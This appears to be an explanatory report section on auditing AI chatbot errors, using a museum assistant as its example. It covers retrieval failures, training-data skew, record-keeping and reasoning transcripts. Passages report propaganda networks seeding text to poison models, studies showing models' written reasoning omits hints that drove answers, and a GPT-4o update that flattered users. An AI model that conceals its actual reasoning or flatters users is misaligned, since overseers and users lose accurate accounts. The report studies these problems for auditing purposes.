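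Errors can also arise as information passes between parts of a system. Many research agents consist of several models. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and a coordinating model called the orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each part's output with what that part had received. They sorted the faults into four types:

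- The statement goes beyond the input (a hallucination).
- The statement matches the input, but that part of the input had no source.
- The input had a source, but the output has no citation.
- The output has a citation, but lacks others that it needs.

One study tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the part that copied snippets from single documents made mistakes in 4% of the sampled sentences, while the part that combined search results into notes made mistakes in 71%. Summarising one document was the least error-prone step in all three systems.

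The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults, where the system had the information but had lost its source. Telling the orchestrator to avoid unsourced material and giving it original snippets instead of rewritten notes raised citation recall by 5% without making the reports worse. The method relies on a model judge that matched people's labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences between the system's parts mean little.

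Standard benchmarks cover only some of these steps. FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, gives a model a long document with each request, and model judges check whether the document supports the whole answer. A good score shows that a model can base its answers on a document it is given, but not whether the museum's software would find the right document.

DRACO also tests searching, using 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, an AI search service. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, the two weakest areas in the test, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source, so an auditor has to put that check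 together by hand.

### When retrieval makes answers worse

Good documents can reduce errors substantially. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* asked 130 neurology questions four times each and graded the answers as right, inaccurate or wrong. GPT-4o alone got 60% right and 12% wrong. With a document collection, it got 87% right and 4% wrong. A system that searched the web got 67% right, but it used a different model, so the difference isn't entirely due to the sources.

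Fact-checking tests support the same conclusion. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports inconsistent gains from built-in web search. OpenAI's models improved moderately, while Google's often failed to find anything useful. Giving the models evidence that the researchers had selected helped far more. The museum should therefore expect better answers from a small set of checked documents than from the open web.

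Irrelevant passages can cause errors when they look relevant. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, a different legal concept with a similar name. A model without that source might have given the right definition from its training or responded that it didn't have one. At the museum, an article about another Elin Marsh could lead the model to give a precise but false birth date, with a citation, instead of a vague answer.

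Outdated passages are harder to recognise because they were once correct. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The answer cited a case that was still valid, but relied on that case's description of an earlier case that had been overruled. Checking the cited case's status would not have caught the error.

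Filtering out old sources can hide the evidence of an error. Magesh and colleagues found that answers from Westlaw's tool sometimes included a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. They suspect that the software removes citations to overruled cases but leaves the sentences that depend on them. The claims most likely to be false would then have no source to check. If the museum withdraws a leaflet, it should remove the text from the collection the tool searches, not just block the link.

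When retrieved passages conflict, a fluent answer may hide the conflict. Suppose the software retrieves the council minutes, which give 1887, and the leaflet with its misprinted 1878. The model can give either year and cite a passage that supports it, so either answer would pass a support check. An auditor can plant such conflicts in a test collection and record whether the assistant mentions them, uses the better source or follows the first passage listed. The usual support measures don't detect this because they compare an answer only with the passages it cites.

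Retrieval can also lead a chatbot to give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have declined to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, the rate at which chatbots spread false information doubled in the year to August 2025. Over the same period, developers had given the chatbots web access and made them less likely to decline a question, so the tests can't show how much each change contributed. An auditor who compares an assistant before and after adding search should therefore count abstentions in both versions. The web also contains pages planted to influence chatbots, which is a problem of skewed sources more than of retrieval.

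### Errors that outlast a published correction

Retrieval should in principle let an assistant pick up a correction as soon as someone publishes it. In August 2026, the charity Full Fact (2026) tested this by asking ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about false claims and fake or mislabeled images circulating online, both before and after it had written about them.

It listed 39 major errors, 33 from before its articles and six from after. Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro still dated footage of a September 2025 march to May 2026 and dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. In the sixth case, Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York.

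The fall from 33 to six is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots used the fact checks. Other publications may have debunked the same images, and a chatbot that varies its answers will sometimes get a question right on the second try. The totals also aren't error rates, because one entry in the list can cover several chatbots.

To explain the remaining errors, an auditor would need to see what each chatbot retrieved. If the fact check was missing from the retrieved passages, the search failed, but if it was there and the answer contradicted it, the model made the error. Images are harder to handle because the software has to work out what an image shows before it can search for articles about it.

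The museum could have the same trouble with its own leaflet. Correcting the file has no effect until the software rebuilds its index of passages. Even then, an old copy on the town's website may rank above the corrected one.

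## Finding errors that come from skewed training data

Correcting the leaflet doesn't change what the model learned from its training text. That text is skewed if it omits some subjects, repeats falsehoods about others, or ties unrelated facts together. Each kind of skew tends to leave a different kind of error:

- Scarce coverage leaves the model guessing. Marsh's birth date in claim 4 is an example, because only one obscure source records the correct one.
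- Repeated falsehood teaches the model a wrong answer. Many texts call the town's bridge the country's first steel bridge, and claim 3 repeats them.
- Misleading association leads the model to fill a gap with a pattern that holds elsewhere. Suppose a visitor asks where Elin Marsh was born and the assistant answers "Sweden". No text says so, but many people called Elin in the training text are Swedish. Marsh was born a mile from the bridge.

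The singleton result of Kalai and colleagues shows that models make errors even when their training text contains no falsehoods. Skew is therefore not the only cause of errors, but it strongly influences which subjects they affect, and an overall error rate doesn't show how errors vary by subject.

### Subjects with little training text

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how a model's recall depends on the amount of text about a topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software scored each reference from 0 to 1 according to whether it was real, correctly described and relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the formula

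quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. According to the formula, having ten times as many works on a topic improves recall about as much as doubling the size of the model.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the test, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of model sizes they tested. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores, and the number of published works is only a rough guide to the amount of training data on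 a topic.

The smallest models can fill the gaps by repeating a title or an author's name. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B listed a first author called Smith for each of the 24 topics.

Error rates vary by country much as they do by topic. WorldBench, a 2024 benchmark, asks the same questions about World Bank figures for different countries. According to *BRoverbs* (2025), models' error rates on it were notably higher for lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. *TiEBe* (2025), which covers notable events, found that models were more accurate about countries with a higher GDP, even for events before the models' training ended. Scarce training text is a plausible reason. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit in which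 South American material made up less than 0.2% of training datasets on average.

A model may also answer a question about Nigeria wrongly because it handles a Nigerian language badly. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes. Native speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics and translated them into English. The researchers put each question to eight models in all five languages, asking about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and compared the answers with official statistics. The table gives the average share of correct answers in English and in Yorùbá, the language with the lowest scores.

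| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, accuracy is about 30 points lower for Nigeria than for the other two countries. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowers accuracy on Nigerian questions by another 9 points, so missing knowledge seems to matter more than language. Not all the answers marked incorrect are false, because the judge also marked refusals as incorrect.

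When the researchers asked in Yorùbá but requested answers in English, accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. The same models did better when the question was also in English, so some of them evidently store facts that they don't produce when asked in Yorùbá. The researchers therefore go too far in concluding that a model lacks any Nigerian fact it gets wrong in Yorùbá.

The 30-point gap may not be entirely due to scarce text either. One report on a 2024 survey supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, and it may be too recent to be in some of the models' training data. Afolabi and colleagues argue against this explanation because the models did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census, getting 9% right, but only three questions draw on that census.

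Accuracy depends on the kind of fact as well as the country. In a follow-up on all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 98% of questions on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. A test about capitals and presidents would have missed this problem. The researchers suspect that the statistics are hard for models to learn because they are mostly in tables inside PDF reports.

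Error rates are harder to compare between languages when the accuracy of the error detector also varies by language. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, compared five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Error rates were higher in languages with less text, and in Icelandic up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained at least one error. But the researchers detected errors with classifiers they had trained on artificial errors, and those classifiers may be less accurate in Icelandic than in English. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that models perform more consistently across languages on questions of universal knowledge than on questions that depend on place or time.

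### Falsehoods that many texts repeat

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes that answer likely. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, avoided false statements in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Replies such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative.

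Larger models generally did worse. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. This may be because larger models learn their training text better, including its superstitions. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, which supports this explanation. However, the test targeted the largest GPT-3's weaknesses, because the researchers had tried out 437 of the questions on that model and kept only those it didn't consistently get right.

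Size no longer has this effect. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. According to the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to the human level at choosing between a true answer and a false one. Training after pretraining explains part of the improvement, but larger models now do better even without it. The website llm-stats lists an average of 59% for 17 models, but it is a poor guide to current models because its top scorer is Phi-3.5-MoE, an older model.

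Some high scores may also reflect how the answers are worded. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could pick the right option in TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has two options per question. According to *judging by the cover*, six features of the wording, such as length and the number of negations, still identify the true option 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of the benchmark's reference answers are also wrong or out of date.

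The museum couldn't infer much about claim 3 from a good TruthfulQA score. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are famous, so many web pages debunk them and developers can train models to avoid them. Probably nobody has done either for the steel bridge. A good score also doesn't show that a model is accurate on topics with scarce coverage. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025), a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters answered 70% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully but got only 4% of SimpleQA's right.

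### Propaganda planted for models to absorb

Some falsehoods are common online because someone wants models to learn them. The Pravda network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. One false story can therefore look like many separate reports.

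Planted text can reach a chatbot through its training data or through web search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for such text in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of the roughly two billion items collected per release.

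DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had only pretraining. DFRLab gave the model the first sentence of known articles to see whether it would reproduce the rest. It reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced nothing from a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The test couldn't cover most Pravda articles because they are newer than the model.

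These results show that a model can memorize propaganda, but not how often this leads to false answers. A model that can reproduce an article may still answer questions about its false claims correctly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traced planted text through developers' usual filters and found that some of it can survive and influence models. Filters can also target propaganda directly. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, removed Russian state propaganda from its training text.

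Evidence on whether the finished chatbots repeat the network's false claims is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that they did so in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test a month later in which researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on its story. NewsGuard had used obscure prompts and, according to the researchers, had counted some answers as repeating false claims when they actually identified the claims as disinformation. But the 5% could also change considerably with different prompts, because the test used only 13.

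All 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites came from prompts about narrow claims that better sources hadn't covered. The researchers attribute the links to these "data voids" rather than to deliberate manipulation. The two explanations are compatible, because planted stories have the least competition on subjects nobody else writes about, such as many details of a small town's history.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a later audit in which the British think tank Demos tested five models in English, German and French on 50 claims from a Russian front organization. The models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of answers and rejected or debunked them in 52%. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without disclosing that the source was under sanctions. These last answers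 may contain no false statements, so an auditor shouldn't add the 30.9% to the error rate. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a retired model that was available only through its API.

A model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict its slant. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) asked four models about ten disputed claims about Russia's war on Ukraine, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. Developers had adapted all four from the same base model for different language communities. The mix of training text, the languages it covered and the format of the prompt affected the models' slant more than their intended community did. An auditor should therefore ask about disputed subjects in every language that users write in.

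### Associations that usually hold

Accurate training data can still mislead a model. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. They linked some of these details to surnames. The surname determined a linked detail with a probability, ρ, that the researchers controlled, and otherwise the software chose the detail at random. They then trained small models on accurate descriptions of half the people and tested the models on people who were not in the training data.

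Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and ρ is 0.9. Among 1,000 people missing from the training text, the surname points to the right city for about 901 (900 through the link and one by chance). A model that always follows the surname is wrong about the other 99, an error rate of about 10%. All of these errors involve people who don't fit the pattern. The model has no information that separates them from the people who do, so its confidence can't show which answers are false.

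In the experiments, several methods that use token probabilities or internal states detected false answers well when ρ was zero, but most of them failed when it was 0.9. Wang and colleagues also trained models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. This training became less effective as ρ rose, and models with a billion parameters had the same problem as those with 100 million. The researchers also prove, for a simplified statistical model, that a learner can memorize all its training examples and still be confident about new cases wherever the association is strong.

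The researchers also looked for this effect in GPT-5 and three other existing models, using questions from SimpleQA. They couldn't control ρ in these models, so they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident and repeated the same answer more often. For two smaller open models, most detectors did barely better than chance on the answers whose names appeared together most often. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiment, because a right answer also tends to appear in the same articles as the subject of the question.

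Full Fact found that chatbots gave one UK nation's rules as if they applied to the whole UK. This error may have a similar cause, if most British text about a subject describes one nation.

The museum can test for an association by changing only the detail it suspects. For example, its auditor can invent an engineer named "Ellen Marsh", give her the same description as Elin, and ask where she was born. If the assistant answers "Sweden" for Elin and "England" for Ellen, it is probably guessing from the first name. The best reply about Ellen would be that the assistant has no record of such a person.

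### Comparing error rates between groups

Suppose 75% of visitors' questions concern well-documented subjects and the assistant answers 5% of those wrongly. The other 25% concern local workers, small firms and other subjects with little text, and it answers 21% of those wrongly. The overall error rate is

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 21% = 9%

The museum might find an overall error rate of 9% acceptable, but a visitor who asks about a local worker is more than four times as likely to get a false answer as one who asks about a famous bridge. Questions about less documented subjects make up a quarter of the total but account for 58% of the errors.

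A published benchmark's overall score can also hide poor results for some regions. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can list facts from Wikipedia, models did worst on African and Asian subjects. But 78% of the questions concern North America, so those low scores hardly affect the overall score.

An auditor can look for such gaps in five steps:

1. Choose the groups before testing, for example by subject, region, period or language.
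2. Write matched questions that ask for the same fact at the same level of detail in each group.
3. Check that the questions are equally difficult apart from the amount of text about their subjects.
4. Judge every group's answers with equal care, and report false answers, abstentions and undecided claims separately for each.
5. Calculate the gap between the error rates, with an interval.

The third step requires some judgment, because a subject with little text is harder for a model by definition. The auditor should match the features that would make a question harder for any reader. A full birth date is harder to guess than a year, and a recent event may be missing from the training text however famous it is. If the auditor asks for a year in every question about well-documented people and a full date in every question about local workers, part of the gap between the two groups will come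 from the type of question. The auditor also shouldn't drop questions that are easy for a model, since this could remove more from one group than from the other.

If the museum also suspects a language problem, it can copy the design of NaijaFacts and ask every question about both kinds of subject in both languages. The results will show whether accuracy depends on the subject, the language or both.

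The gap needs an interval because each group's rate is an estimate. If the auditor checks n₁ answers in one group and n₂ in the other, and finds error rates of r₁ and r₂, the usual 95% margin on the gap is

1.96 × √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂)

Suppose the auditor checks one claim in each of 400 answers, 300 about well-documented subjects and 100 about other subjects. If the error rates are 5% and 21%, the gap is 16 points with a margin of error of 8.4 points, so the true gap is probably between about 8 and 24 points. Checking 200 of each would reduce the margin to 6.4 points, but the auditor would then have to weight the two error rates by 75% and 25% to get the overall rate.

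A model judge can make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose it catches 90% of the errors about well-documented subjects but only half of those about other subjects, and raises no false alarms. The measured error rates will be 4.5% and 10.5% instead of 5% and 21%, so the gap will shrink from 16 points to 6. This is a realistic worry because *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model it tested checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. People therefore need to check a sample of the judge's verdicts in each group.

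### Which checks still work

The checks described so far don't fail equally on all three kinds of error. The table shows what an auditor can usually expect.

| Check | Scarce coverage (Marsh's birth date) | Repeated falsehood (the steel bridge) | Misleading association (Marsh's birthplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reference works | Often contain nothing | May repeat the falsehood | Work if they cover the person |
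| Resampling | Usually exposes the guess | Usually misses the error | Often misses the error |
| Second model | Usually gives another answer | May agree | May agree |
| Web search | May find only a poor source | May return the falsehood | Works if a reliable page has the fact |
| Primary records | Work if they survive | Work | Work if they survive |

Reference works have many of the same gaps as the training text, partly because developers train models on them. TiEBe takes its events from Wikipedia's pages on each year's notable events, so an event that Wikipedia's editors left out can't appear in the test. An audit can just as easily leave out a local worker who has no encyclopedia entry.

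These gaps can make the assistant look better than it is. Suppose it makes 100 claims about local workers, 21 of them false. Using reference works, the auditor confirms 54 claims and refutes 6, but finds nothing on the other 40. If the auditor drops those 40, the error rate appears to be 6 out of 60, or 10%, rather than 21%. So if the share of undecided claims differs greatly between groups, that is a warning that the auditor needs better sources.

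Resampling probably does little to expose falsehoods that a model repeats, as the low detector scores on repeated errors suggest. In the test of Kremlin-linked claims, three of the four chatbots changed whether they supported the claim between runs on only 3% to 4% of prompts. Several chatbots also supported false claims on the same prompts, which fits the evidence that models' errors are correlated. Choosing a model from another part of the world didn't help in NaijaFacts either, since no American, European or Chinese model got more than 31% of the Nigerian questions right in any language.

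The study of fact-checking across regions included systems that could search, and it still found lower accuracy for the Global South. When a subject has few good sources, a system that searches can cite a planted story instead of saying "I don't know".

Still, automated checks can catch errors on rare subjects when the source they check against is nearly complete. Smith and colleagues checked their models' references with SourceVerify, a program that searches several scholarly databases. In 301 human ratings, people judged about 148 references invented or doubtful, and SourceVerify had certified none of them as real. By the rule of three, it might still accept up to about 2% of such references. It also failed to confirm 17 real works, all of which the models had described with at least one mistake. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, but the other four did the ratings used for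 these figures.

That success depends on the databases, which cover scholarly works far better than any source covers a town's bridges. Models themselves also catch some repeated falsehoods, as the Demos audit and the later TruthfulQA results show, but the museum can't expect them to catch a false local story that nobody has publicly corrected.

Primary records are the best remedy because they don't depend on how often a story has appeared. The engineering register refutes claim 3 however many guidebooks repeat it. A parish register could settle where Marsh was born. Afolabi and colleagues used software to copy the statistics for their 54-country test from official databases, so that no model could invent a figure in the answer key. They also took each statistic from the same source for every country, because official sources sometimes disagree. But archives have gaps too, and may hold far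 more about engineers than about the people who riveted the bridge.

Local experts can find records that don't appear in a web search and notice when a question rests on a false assumption. The native speakers who wrote the NaijaFacts questions also supplied the Nigerian answers from official statistics. But local experts can also repeat false stories, and a guide may have told visitors the steel bridge story for 30 years. The auditor should therefore ask experts for documents as well as answers, and consult someone from outside the town.

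When developers publish their training text, an auditor can also search it for the source of an error. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for the longest stretches of a model's output that appear there word for word, then ranks the documents that contain them. If hundreds of documents called the town's bridge the country's first steel bridge, that would suggest the model had learned a repeated falsehood. If a search of the full text for Marsh's name found no birth date, scarce coverage would be the more likely cause.

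The tool looks for exact matches, so it can miss a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source first much less often than a rival method did. A match also doesn't prove that a document caused the error, since the model may have learned the same claim from other texts.

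The museum's supplier is unlikely to publish its training text, so the museum can't trace its own assistant's errors this way. It could put the same questions to an open model and trace those answers. If the open model also gives the town's bridge as an answer, and the trace leads to dozens of travel pages, the museum will have a list of pages that spread the story, but no proof that its own assistant learned it from them.

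## Keeping records that let an error be traced

The museum can't search its supplier's training text, but it can record what happens after a visitor asks a question. An audit record documents a request, the system that answered it, the sources used, the output and the checks made. A good record lets an outsider reconstruct an answer months later without relying on anyone's memory or asking the assistant again.

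### What a record holds

The table is a short sample record for the answer about the bridge. The last column gives a question that nobody could answer if the museum hadn't stored that item.

| Item | Sample entry | Unanswerable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and channel | 9 October 2026, 14:32 UTC, chat window in the lobby | Did the visitor see this before or after the museum withdrew its leaflet? |
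| Full prompt | "Tell me about the town bridge and who designed it." No earlier messages | Did the visitor bring up the steel bridge story first? |
| Hidden instructions | Version 12, full text, including "Always name a source" | Did the museum itself push the assistant to name a book? |
| Model | Requested "chat-large"; answered by "chat-large-2026-08-14" | Is the model that made the errors still in use? |
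| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no seed | How often do these settings produce the same birth date? |
| Tool calls | One leaflet search, for "bridge designer" | Did the assistant search for Marsh's birth date? |
| Retrieved passages | Leaflet 7, three paragraphs, full text as of that day | Which of the five claims appear in the leaflet? |
| Output | Full text of the answer | What did the visitor see? |
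| Checks | 12 October, A. Lind: claims 1 and 2 right; 3, 4 and 5 wrong; copies of the evidence and a list of catalogs searched | Did anyone check claim 5, and where did they look? |
| Human decisions | 13 October, curator: withdrew leaflet 7 because of claim 3 | Who knew about the error, and when? |

The retrieved passages are often the most useful item for tracing an error. Suppose leaflet 7 has the misprinted opening year and the steel bridge story, and mentions neither Marsh's birth nor any book. Claim 3 matches the story, so it may have come from the leaflet. The auditor can test this by removing the story from a copy of the leaflet and asking the question again. Claims 4 and 5 match nothing that the software retrieved. Claim 1 contradicts the leaflet, so the correct year probably came from the model's training.

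The record needs the leaflet's text, not just a link to it. If the museum corrects the leaflet in November, an auditor who follows the link in December will not find the steel bridge story and may conclude that the model made it up. The museum can save space by storing each version of a document once and noting in each record which version and paragraphs the model received.

The hidden instructions may help explain claim 5. The sample version requires the assistant to name a source every time, and the search had returned no book. If the museum keeps the exact wording on file, it can ask the question 20 times with that line and 20 times without it, and compare how often an invented book appears.

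The record needs two entries for the model because the name in a request is often a general label. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of standard field names from an open-source monitoring project, has one field for the model requested, such as "gpt-4", and another for the model that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613". The second name identifies a particular release, so the record still shows which model answered if the supplier later points "gpt-4" at a newer one.

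Recording the time of each answer helps trace errors caused by the infrastructure that runs a model, which an exact version name can't reveal. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had degraded some of Claude's answers during the previous weeks. One bug sent requests to wrongly configured servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of the requests to one model. A customer's log could have shown the right version name throughout, but the time of each answer would have let the customer compare the log with Anthropic's report.

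### Why asking again may give a different answer

Storing the answer is useful even if the museum has the prompt, the model version and the settings, because sending the same request again often gives a different answer. The most familiar reason is random sampling.

Suppose a visitor complains that the assistant gave Marsh's birth date as 9 August 1849, and the museum kept no record of the answer. That date appeared once in the auditor's ten resamples. If the assistant gives that date 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it won't appear in ten replays, so its absence wouldn't refute the complaint. Some suppliers let customers set a seed, a number that determines the random draws, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

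The model may also have changed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users too much, and withdrew it within days. Someone who repeated a question from that week a month later would have been testing a different system under the same name.

An assistant that searches the web depends on pages that other people can edit or delete. Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. A replay may therefore retrieve a corrected page, a different page or nothing.

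Answers can vary even when the prompt, model and sources stay the same and the temperature is zero. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab tested a large open model, Qwen3-235B, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

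All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are true and this first difference didn't create an error. But a single replay to confirm a stored answer would have had at most an 8% chance of matching it word for word.

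The differences come from rounding. A computer stores these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because the computer rounds 1234 down each time. But 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240, because it rounds 1238 up.

A supplier's server processes requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up long sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. This usually makes no visible difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first. The rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

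The same prompt can produce different outputs because the server processes it in a batch with other people's requests, and a user can't control how many of those there are at that moment. A server that receives exactly the same batch will produce exactly the same output. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the unpredictable order in which the processor's parallel cores finish, which many engineers had blamed, isn't the main cause.

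The researchers rewrote the operations that depended on batch size to always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open programs for running models, now have deterministic modes that follow the same approach. SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of about 34%. These modes are useful to organizations that run their own models, but an auditor who replays a request on different hardware or with a different version of the software may still get a different answer.

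The museum rents its model, so it can't choose how the supplier batches requests. It should store every answer it may later need to examine. Replaying requests still helps estimate how often the assistant makes a given error, but it can't establish what a particular visitor saw.

### Making later changes visible

An outsider also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the log. For example, after a complaint about the steel bridge, an employee could delete claim 3 from the stored answer. A hash chain makes such a change detectable.

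A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

The museum could build and check a chain in five steps:

1. The software writes the first record, r₁, and calculates its hash, h₁ = H(r₁).
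2. It joins h₁ to the second record and hashes them together, so h₂ = H(h₁, r₂).
3. It does the same for every later record, so hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ).
4. Each night, the museum sends the latest hash to an outside body, such as the town archive, which notes the date.
5. An auditor later recalculates the chain from the stored records and compares the results with the archive's copies.

Suppose the museum stores 100 records on Monday and sends h₁₀₀ to the archive that night. On Tuesday, the employee edits record 40. This changes h₄₀ and every hash after it, so the chain no longer ends in the value the archive holds. The employee could recalculate the last 61 hashes to make the museum's log consistent, but couldn't change the copy in the archive. Without the fourth step, the chain offers little protection against someone who controls the whole log.

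The chain protects records only after the archive receives a hash. The employee could have edited record 40 on Monday afternoon and recalculated the chain before the nightly transfer. More frequent transfers would leave less time for such an edit.

A hash chain also doesn't guarantee that a record is accurate. If the server's clock is wrong, or a reviewer marks a claim "checked" without opening the engineering register, the chain preserves the false entry. It doesn't prove that the log is complete either, because the software could leave out a conversation before calculating a hash.

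A receipt would partly solve the problem of missing records. The chat window could give each visitor a hash of the conversation, digitally signed by the museum. Outsiders can check the signature but can't forge it. If a visitor later presented a valid receipt that matched nothing in the log, the museum couldn't deny that a record was missing. This works only for visitors who keep their receipts.

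### What written reasoning is worth as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the museum can store that text too. The written reasoning may leave out the factor that decided the answer, even though it reads like an explanation.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave two chatbots multiple-choice questions with prompts that favored a particular option. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the bias and often gave plausible reasons for the wrong option.

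*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested newer models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint and selected the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Those hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. DeepSeek-R1's letter-by-letter count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is an example of reasoning that contributes to the answer.

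The model's written reasoning is probably least informative about errors like claim 4, because recalling a birthday requires no intermediate steps. If the reasoning includes "Marsh was born on 4 March 1851, as I recall", the auditor can't tell whether the model had learned that date or was guessing. Resampling would be better evidence of which it was.

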